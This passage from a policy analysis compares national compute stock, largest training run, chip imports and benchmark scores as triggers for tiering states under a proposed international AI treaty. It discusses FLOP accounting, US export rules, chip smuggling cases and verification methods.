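Electricity data can support the satellite images, because data centres draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But a 10-megawatt data centre can look like a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. Utility records also miss power that a company generates for itself. Xie and colleagues project that such on-site generation will supply 20 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030, mainly because grid connections take so long. A state whose companies generate their own power may therefore not be trying to conceal data centres.

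Even an accurate meter reading doesn't show exactly how many chips a site holds. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10,000 H100-equivalents to 10 megawatts, a 100-megawatt site would hold 100,000. At the ratio of xAI's Colossus, it would hold about 67,000. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading supercomputers rose by 34 per cent a year. If that continues, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold 24,000 in three years without becoming easier to detect.

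Inspectors still have to check suspicious sites one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. An international agency could probably visit that many. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, not counting the ordinary buildings that resemble them.

Enforcing some draft treaties would require finding very small sites. *A Narrow Path*, one of the proposals in the comparison, would license computing clusters of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second or more, which is about 100 H100s, and Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 H100s or more. Under a trigger based on national stock, a few missed sites of that size would rarely change a state's tier. But forty sites with 2,500 H100-equivalents each would together bring a state to 100,000, and satellites might find none of them. The best protection is a registry that tracks chips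 before they reach the sites.

### An early signal of a general capacity

Stock normally rises before capability does, because a developer has to install its chips before it can train a model on them. Norland, for example, crossed its threshold at least three months before it could have finished a ninety-day run on all of its chips. Slow reporting can eliminate this warning time. If a state's stock grows as fast as the world's, by a factor of 3.3 a year, it is 1.8 times what six-month-old records show. A state listed at 60,000 H100-equivalents could already have about 109,000. Quarterly declarations would reduce the gap, and a registry updated whenever chips are installed would nearly close it.

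It is also fairly hard for a state to understate its stock without giving up real capacity, unless it hides chips or exploits the rules on who counts as the holder. The main loophole is the definition of "held". If the treaty counts only chips in operation, a state can put 20,000 of them in storage before each count and reinstall them afterwards. Counting every chip that has not been destroyed or exported avoids this, but companies would then have to prove they had scrapped old ones.

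The main weakness of national compute stock is that it does not track risk closely. The same chips can train a frontier model, recommend videos or answer customers' questions, and most of them belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI capacity probably goes to uses outside the top laboratories, though it adds that their share may become much larger within a few years. Prabhakar and colleagues note that public sources rarely show how fully a company uses its clusters. A country with a large cloud industry could therefore enter the strict tier without having any developer near the frontier.

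A small compute stock is more informative than a large one. A state with 5,000 H100-equivalents cannot train a frontier model at home in any reasonable time, though it may rent chips abroad or download an existing model. Compute stock is therefore more useful for ruling out domestic frontier training than for identifying which states are doing it.

A state's usable capacity also depends on how its chips are grouped. Two states can have equal stocks when one has a single giant campus and the other has hundreds of server rooms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Drafters could count only sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would exclude much ordinary commercial computing and cover the sites that satellites can find. But developers can combine sites.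 Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained models across several supercomputers, so a state with many medium-sized data centres might have more usable capacity than this count would include.

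## The largest domestic training run

The largest domestic training run is the highest training compute of any single model attributed to the state. It measures what a state's developers have done, while a compute stock measures only how much they could train. Under this indicator, a large cloud industry would not be enough to move a state up a tier. Whether a run on rented chips abroad counts as domestic depends on the attribution rule.

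A single training run can indicate a state's overall AI capability because a frontier run takes tens of thousands of chips, months of deliberate work and a team that can keep the chips running together. More compute also tends to produce a better model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites data on 231 language models in which those trained in larger runs were clearly better at predicting the next piece of text. It also reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a state whose largest run is a tenth the size of the world's largest is about a year and a half behind.

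### Two ways to count the operations

Inspectors can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method is the calculation already used for Norland: chips × peak speed × utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve) × time. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second, for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

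50,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to know from outside. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, so an inspector who knew only the chips and the dates could only estimate this run at between 8.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total also depends on precision, since with 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation the chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 100 days. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by switching to a lower-precision format.

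The parameter method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. For each token in training, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so by this estimate its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, only about 7 per cent more.

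Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model used all its parameters for each token, the total would be twenty times higher.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 published estimates and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators take the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product). If the hardware method gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ and the parameter method 1.2 × 10²⁶, the official figure would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶.

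If only one method is practical, they prefer the hardware method because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a company's designs and data. But it can't distinguish training from other work on the same chips, and it misses operations on machines the developer doesn't control.

### What belongs in the total

Adding up a training run's compute is easy once everyone agrees which operations to include. The EU AI Act refers to a model's "cumulative" training compute, and Erben and colleagues propose defining this to include, by default, any computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. A developer could exclude a computation only by showing that it made no such contribution. In doubtful cases, regulators would count a computation if it either updates the model itself or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

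This matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The attempts can take far more computation than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have captured 0.2 per cent of the computation. Under the default rule the games count too, because they depended on how well the program was playing at the time.

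Reinforcement learning is also becoming a larger part of language model training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on large amounts of text. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage for Llama 3.1, fine-tuning on example answers, used about 1 per cent as much compute as the initial training.

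Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate it out of a training run's total if other developers could reuse the data, as they would for a dataset written by people. This compute is also hard to count, because a developer may generate ten or a hundred answers and keep one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do include it in the total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

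The two approaches also differ on distillation. Erben and colleagues would count the operations that the stronger "teacher" model uses to produce outputs for the new one, but not the teacher's own training. The Commission's guidelines also count the teacher's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Suppose a company in Sudland uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distill an Estmark model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sudland's largest run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the first approach and 2.05 × 10²⁶ under the second. The larger figure is probably a better guide to what the new model can do, but it would move Sudland up a tier for training that took place in Estmark.

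A treaty for states has reason to count discarded training runs, unlike the JRC study. Erben and colleagues exclude experiments and abandoned branches because they are concerned with models that companies release in the EU. But if Estmark's leading laboratory completes a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and shelves the result, Estmark has still shown that it can complete a run of that size, and the trained model still exists. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether or not anybody releases the model.

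Successive updates to a model raise a similar problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ each quarter. The model passes 10²⁶ FLOP with the third update if the compute is added together, but if each update counts as a separate run, the largest run stays at 6 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for post-training, but it is unclear from their definitions whether several rounds on the same model are added together. If developers come to train their models continuously, there will be no obvious point at which to total the compute.

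Some exceptions in the JRC study would be risky in a treaty. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, although they acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute. They would also let developers omit minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer with a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could omit 19 per cent of it and report 9.7 × 10²⁵, just under a threshold of 10²⁶.

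### The thresholds in draft treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits on training compute: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website uses the same figures as Scher and colleagues but a different approval procedure. The last column of the table shows how soon the 50,000 H100s in the worked example would reach each threshold.

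| Draft | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Time on 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Report before the run, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, possible monitoring | 8 minutes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 10²² | Report before the run, approval by an international agency (automatic after 30 days unless it replies or asks for more time) | 8 minutes |
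| Both of these drafts | 10²³, for post-training | Ban | 1.4 hours |
| Both of these drafts | 10²⁴ | Ban | 14 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | 6 days |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | Licence | 6 days |
| *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Ban | 19 months |

Scher and colleagues set their ban slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed a run almost six times as large as the one in the worked example.

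The lowest of these thresholds, 10²² FLOP, would be of little use for sorting states. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, can reach it in about a week if they run at 8 bits and 50 per cent utilisation. Almost any country with a well-equipped university could do this. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

A trigger at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would separate states more clearly. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Erben and colleagues favour raising that threshold to 10²⁶ because some projections had hundreds of models passing 10²⁵ by 2026.

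### Checking a declared run

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must give inspectors an estimate of the compute and access to the code and training data. Inspectors can then check whether the hardware and parameter estimates agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which leaves plenty of room to under-report a run near a threshold. The developer of the 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP run could claim 21 per cent utilisation, within the normal range, and report 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it also halved the number of training tokens in its report, both estimates would come out at about half the true figure.

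At one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, the run would use about 120 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Electricity records would also help to confirm how many chips ran and for how long, but they would be only a rough guide to how well the developer used them.

An inspector can use a cloud company's billing records to calculate the largest training run a customer could have completed. Ansari reports that software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, based on signs such as power draw and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. It also works less well when training is spread over several providers. Cloud records are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

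Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would pick an interval, start from the saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result closely matches the next copy, since large systems rarely give exactly the same result twice. This would expose a false claim about utilisation, because inspectors would see how fast the code runs. Repeating one day of the example run would occupy all 50,000 chips for a day, or 5,000 of them for ten days. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such re-runs, and four include cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained. A re-run confirms that the declared work is genuine, but inspectors still need an account of the remaining chip time to rule out other work.

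A meter on each chip would be simpler. H100s already have operation counters, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined cheat because they are debugging tools that firmware can access. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

### Runs that nobody declares

A developer can avoid inspection by not reporting the run. Governments could catch this by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must, and add up the chip-hours each one uses. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a provider could alert the authorities when a customer reached 7 million. For developers that own their chips, governments would need a register of large clusters, and the limits on finding hidden sites apply here too.

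Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a training run's compute from the model's performance. If a model does much better on tests than its declared compute would predict, its developer may have understated the run. But better algorithms, better data or distillation from a strong teacher model would produce the same discrepancy. The method also requires a model to test, and a state hiding a run would presumably hide the model too.

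Employees may be the best source of information about a country's largest training run. A frontier run involves engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers, any of whom could report it if the treaty protected them. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. A treaty would have to extend similar protection to countries where reporting to a foreign body may count as espionage.

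### Splitting a run or stopping short

Besides spreading a run over several cloud providers, a developer can divide the work among several models. Erben and colleagues do not add up the compute of an ensemble, which is a group of separate models with software that sends each question to the most suitable one. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each could therefore work together without crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that an ensemble rarely gains abilities that none of its members has, so leaving ensembles uncounted may matter little. Dividing one model's training among ten sites is more serious, because the result is still one large model. A treaty can address this on paper by counting compute per model rather than per site.

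Inspectors then have to discover that the sites are working together. Chips in ordinary training exchange results every few seconds, which requires very fast links. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips are networked to do a job together at any speed. Sending a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits over a 25-gigabit link takes about eleven minutes. That is far too slow for ordinary training, but tolerable if each site trains alone for several hours between exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slow links to make compute limits harder to enforce, because the same run could be spread across many small facilities.

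The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to train just below it. A developer facing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can plan a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ and lose very little performance, because performance improves smoothly with compute. Many runs would probably end just below any threshold that carried serious duties. Drafters could require developers to report runs from half the threshold upwards, which would at least show inspectors which runs fell just short. Staying ten times below the threshold would normally mean accepting a noticeably weaker model, unless the developer had found a more efficient way to train one.

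### Timing and closeness to risk

A developer knows the rough size of a training run well before it starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the hardware three to twelve months ahead and commit the chips between a few days and two weeks before training. They recommend notification when the chips are committed, because the size estimate is reliable by then, with more detail once the model exists. Since training typically takes two to six months, a trigger based on committed runs would take effect at least that long before the model is finished. Compute stock usually rises even earlier.

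If a state is reclassified on early notice of a training run, it could move up a tier for a run that its developer then cancels. Drafters could make the change provisional until the run has used the stated amount of compute.

The opposite problem is that a state's record never falls. If Norland's only laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then moves to Estmark, Norland keeps the record and perhaps its tier. A treaty could count only training runs from the past three years, but then, as with a relative threshold, a state could drop a tier even though its old model still worked just as well.

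The size of a state's largest training run tracks risk more closely than its compute stock does, because it reflects a decision to build one powerful model, but it is still an imprecise indicator. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and class it as near the frontier in 2025, so a state with R1 as its largest run would have stayed well below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A small amount of extra training can also greatly improve a model's skill in one area. Erben and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning with about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a small model's score on a set of maths problems from 45 to 68 per cent. They find that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any one task. Performance on particular tasks would matter most for a treaty concerned with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

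Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them mainly through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. Epoch AI has since concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. It attributed the drop to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests. If the models had come from different states, this indicator would have ranked the state with the weaker model higher.

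One reversal does not end the general trend, and Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they have. OpenAI did not publish the compute used for either model, so Epoch AI's comparison is an estimate, and there are no public estimates for the closed models of 2026.

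## Chip imports

The chip imports indicator measures the processing capacity of the AI chips that enter a state over a given period, usually a year. Outsiders rarely see a training run, but most of the chips used for it crossed a border first, with a customs declaration and an invoice. The indicator is appealing because the exporting country also has a record of the chips, so inspectors don't have to rely on the importer alone.

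### From imports to stock

Suppose Sudland and Estmark each start the year with 60,000 H100-equivalents and import another 50,000. Sudland's factories build most of the imported chips into servers for foreign customers. Estmark exports no chips and has its own chip plant.

| H100-equivalents | Sudland | Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| + Imports | 50,000 | 50,000 |
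| + Domestic production | 0 | 20,000 |
| − Re-exports | 35,000 | 0 |
| − Chips scrapped | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Stock at year's end | 72,000 | 127,000 |

A trigger at a stock of 100,000 chips would move only Estmark to the stricter tier, while a trigger at 40,000 imports a year would move both Estmark and Sudland. Subtracting re-exports would correct the result for Sudland, whose net imports are 15,000, but would still not count the output of Estmark's plant.

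Under an annual threshold of 40,000 chips, a state could import 39,000 a year for five years and accumulate 195,000 without ever crossing the threshold. A running total would prevent this, but it would omit chips that arrived before its starting date unless the treaty also required an initial inventory.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, came closer than any other measure to a numerical import limit for each state. Like the US computer export rules of the 1990s, it put countries into tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists the tiers in full. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and companies based there could buy advanced chips almost freely. Tier 3 covered Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and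 Iran, and BIS would normally refuse licences for them. Every other country was in Tier 2 and had a quota.

BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but total processing performance (TPP) multiplies speed by bit length, so its TPP is the same at both. Using TPP therefore avoids having to choose a single precision, a choice that could change a state's total in H100-equivalents. But TPP ignores memory bandwidth, so it understates how useful chips such as the H20 are for inference.

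Each Tier 2 country could receive a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse any beyond it. A country that used up its three-year quota in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. A country could raise its quota to as much as 1.58 billion TPP by giving the US government certain assurances.

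Much of what a Tier 2 country could import did not count towards its quota. Any buyer outside Tier 3 could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a firm could not raise its limit by splitting orders among them. But thirty unrelated firms could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than their country's three-year quota.

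BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies that passed a security review, called validated end users, had separate allowances. CSIS calculates that an approved company from a Tier 2 country could have built up about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. An approved Tier 1 company could place up to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country, which would be 350,000 H100-equivalents for a company with 5 million, the number Google has now.

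A country could therefore have stayed within a quota of 50,000 while its stock grew by several hundred thousand. This made some sense for the United States, which trusted the approved companies to keep chips away from China. A treaty meant to track how much computing power a country was acquiring would have to count those companies' chips as well.

### Politics decided the tiers

BIS named the countries in Tiers 1 and 3 and put every other country in Tier 2, regardless of how many chips it imported. A country's tier determined its import limit, and a Tier 2 country that used up its quota stayed in Tier 2 but got no more licences. Under a treaty trigger, the measured quantity of chips imported would instead determine a state's tier.

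CSIS points out that Tier 1 excluded NATO members Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore were in Tier 2 with Yemen. CSIS suspects that Washington wanted Tier 1 partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own. Yemen had the same quota as Malaysia, which analysts expected to have about 3.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2027.

The classification annoyed several allies, including Poland and Israel, according to Steptoe (2025), and critics warned that the limits would push Tier 2 countries towards Chinese suppliers. A trigger based on measured imports might cause less offence because a government could check the figure that determined its tier, though the government would probably still object to the threshold.

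### What replaced the quotas

The quotas never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but a few days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, through the same interim rule that restricted rented chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

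The new rule has no national quotas. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS added Malaysia, Singapore and three others because of the risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS set no numerical threshold for the risk of diversion, and crossing the rule's 12 million TPP threshold for rented computing does not change a country's category.

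BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a different kind of numerical limit for China. In January 2026, BIS began to review licence applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States. This is a relative threshold, but it applies to each product separately, so it does not cap China's total imports.

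### What trade records show

Customs services classify goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes that has no code for AI chips. An AI chip shipped on its own usually falls under "processors and controllers" (8542.31), together with the chips in phones and cars. A server containing eight H100s can have the same code (8471.50) as an ordinary office server. Customs records also give value and weight, which help analysts pick out likely AI servers because AI servers cost far more per kilogram than most computers.

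Value is a poor guide to computing power, however. Bloomberg used trade records to trace about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese firms, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* (2026). That would buy 184,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's figures. But some of the money may have paid for networking equipment, and some for newer chips that cost more and do more than twice as much work, so the same value could correspond to very different totals in H100-equivalents.

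The same chip can also cross several borders. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a contractor in Mexico might build them into servers for an American data centre. Mexico's imports would rise even though none of the chips stayed there. The Diffusion Rule's quotas excluded chips sent abroad for manufacturing, but exporters had to record how many entered and left each factory and update the figures at least every six months.

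Inspectors could compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports. These paired figures, called mirror statistics, often disagree even when both governments are honest. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January may be counted in different years. If goods travel from Taiwan to Malaysia through Singapore, Taiwan may record them as exports to Singapore while Malaysia records them as imports from Taiwan. A gap therefore gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of smuggling.

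Sellers' records are better because they show exactly which chips a customer bought. Only a few companies sell advanced AI chips in large numbers, so an agency could collect their records fairly easily. It would need delivery addresses as well as invoices. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, where many customers are billed, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent. Companies that make chips for their own use, such as Google, would also have to report transfers between their data centres, since no sale takes place.

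Export licences are a third source, and US licences cover an unusually broad range of shipments. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that US export law applies to advanced AMD and Nvidia chips wherever they are made. But a licence only permits a shipment and doesn't show that it took place. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped".

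Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so the approvals covered at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, or 80 per cent of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. A trigger based on licences would therefore have counted a large increase in China's chips, most of which did not happen.

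### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. According to Steptoe, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2023 that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China. By 2025, CNAS put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in total is right, and the chips in its main count for China are all legal, smuggling accounts for more than a third of China's stock.

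Smuggling can distort the figures for two states. If a company imports 20,000 chips into Malaysia and secretly sends them on to China, Malaysia's total is 20,000 too high and China's is 20,000 too low. Malaysia could then move up a tier under the treaty while China stays where it was.

Criminal cases show how smugglers falsify the records that such a treaty would use. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where their equipment would end up. That November, US prosecutors charged four people over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The smugglers in that case had relabelled chips and misdescribed them in shipping documents. At $25,000 per chip,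 $160 million is about 6,400 chips, or 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate.

The main case of 2026 concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers. In March, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

Investigations can take years. Since 2024, US authorities have been looking into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and prosecutors have not charged it. A treaty secretariat with weaker powers than the US government would probably take at least as long to correct a state's import figures.

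### Chips that never cross a border

Import records also omit chips that a state makes for itself. This matters most for China, and estimates of its output are rough. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is above Kessler's maximum, and the 2026 figure is only a plan.

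Huawei's 910C has a nominal 16-bit speed about four fifths that of the H100. If Huawei met its target, it would add about 480,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock in a year without changing China's recorded chip imports. More effective US export controls give China more reason to build its own chips, so its imports are likely to become a worse guide to its capacity.

Exporting states pose a similar problem. Taiwan could keep a large share of the chips that TSMC makes there and still record few imports. The United States now imports most of its AI chips, but TSMC has begun to make Nvidia chips in Arizona. If more of the manufacturing and packaging moves there, American imports could fall while the country's compute stock continues to grow. A treaty could count domestic production together with net imports, but inspectors would then need records from chip factories as well as ports, which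 would give them most of what a chip registry requires.

### An early signal that buyers can shift

Imports rise earlier than the other three indicators, but this advantage is much smaller if buyers know a limit is coming. Steptoe lists early bulk orders among the ways Chinese firms have dealt with US export controls.

The Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days' notice. To discourage a rush, BIS planned to count shipments from 1 January 2025, about two weeks before it published the rule. But the rule's text refers to a total of licensed chips, and buyers in countries such as Singapore did not need a licence until May, so their shipments before then might not have counted. BIS released the November 2026 rule only days before it took effect and gave shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

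Negotiating and ratifying a treaty usually takes years, and a state that expects an import limit can stockpile chips in the meantime. An inventory at the start of the treaty would account for those chips if inspectors could find them all.

A state's annual chip imports can also be low when it is most capable. If Norland imports 300,000 chips in one year and none in the next, it may train its largest model in the second year.

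## Turning benchmark results into a legal threshold

Officials can add up chips and operations, but they can't add up results from different tests. One state's best model may answer 74 per cent of a set of science questions, while another's solves 90 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Before a treaty can place the two states in tiers, somebody has to combine such percentages into one number and set a threshold for it.

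The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives a detailed method regulators could use to test for these capabilities. The method assesses individual models, but a treaty could apply the same steps to each state's best model.

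### From four scores to one

The first step is to choose the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are widely accepted, varied, public and still hard enough to separate the best models. As a rule of thumb, a test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions with ten possible answers each
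- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks
- small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test models as agents, working through long software tasks with tools

The second step is a fixed protocol. On the first four benchmarks, the model gets no worked examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Testers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the others. For the agent tests, they give the model a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool.

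Next, the regulator combines the scores with a statistical technique called principal component analysis. It takes many models' scores, puts each benchmark's scores on a common scale, and finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this with four benchmarks and 33 models. Their weighted sum accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between models, and they interpret it as general capability. To score a model, the regulator writes each test result as a fraction and multiplies MMLU-Pro by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98. It then adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

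The last step is to pick a reference model and use its score as the threshold. For illustration, they chose GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

Their own figure is 0.99 because they used unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models reached it. The table shows five of the models, with each developer's home state added.

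| Model | Home state | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | United States | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
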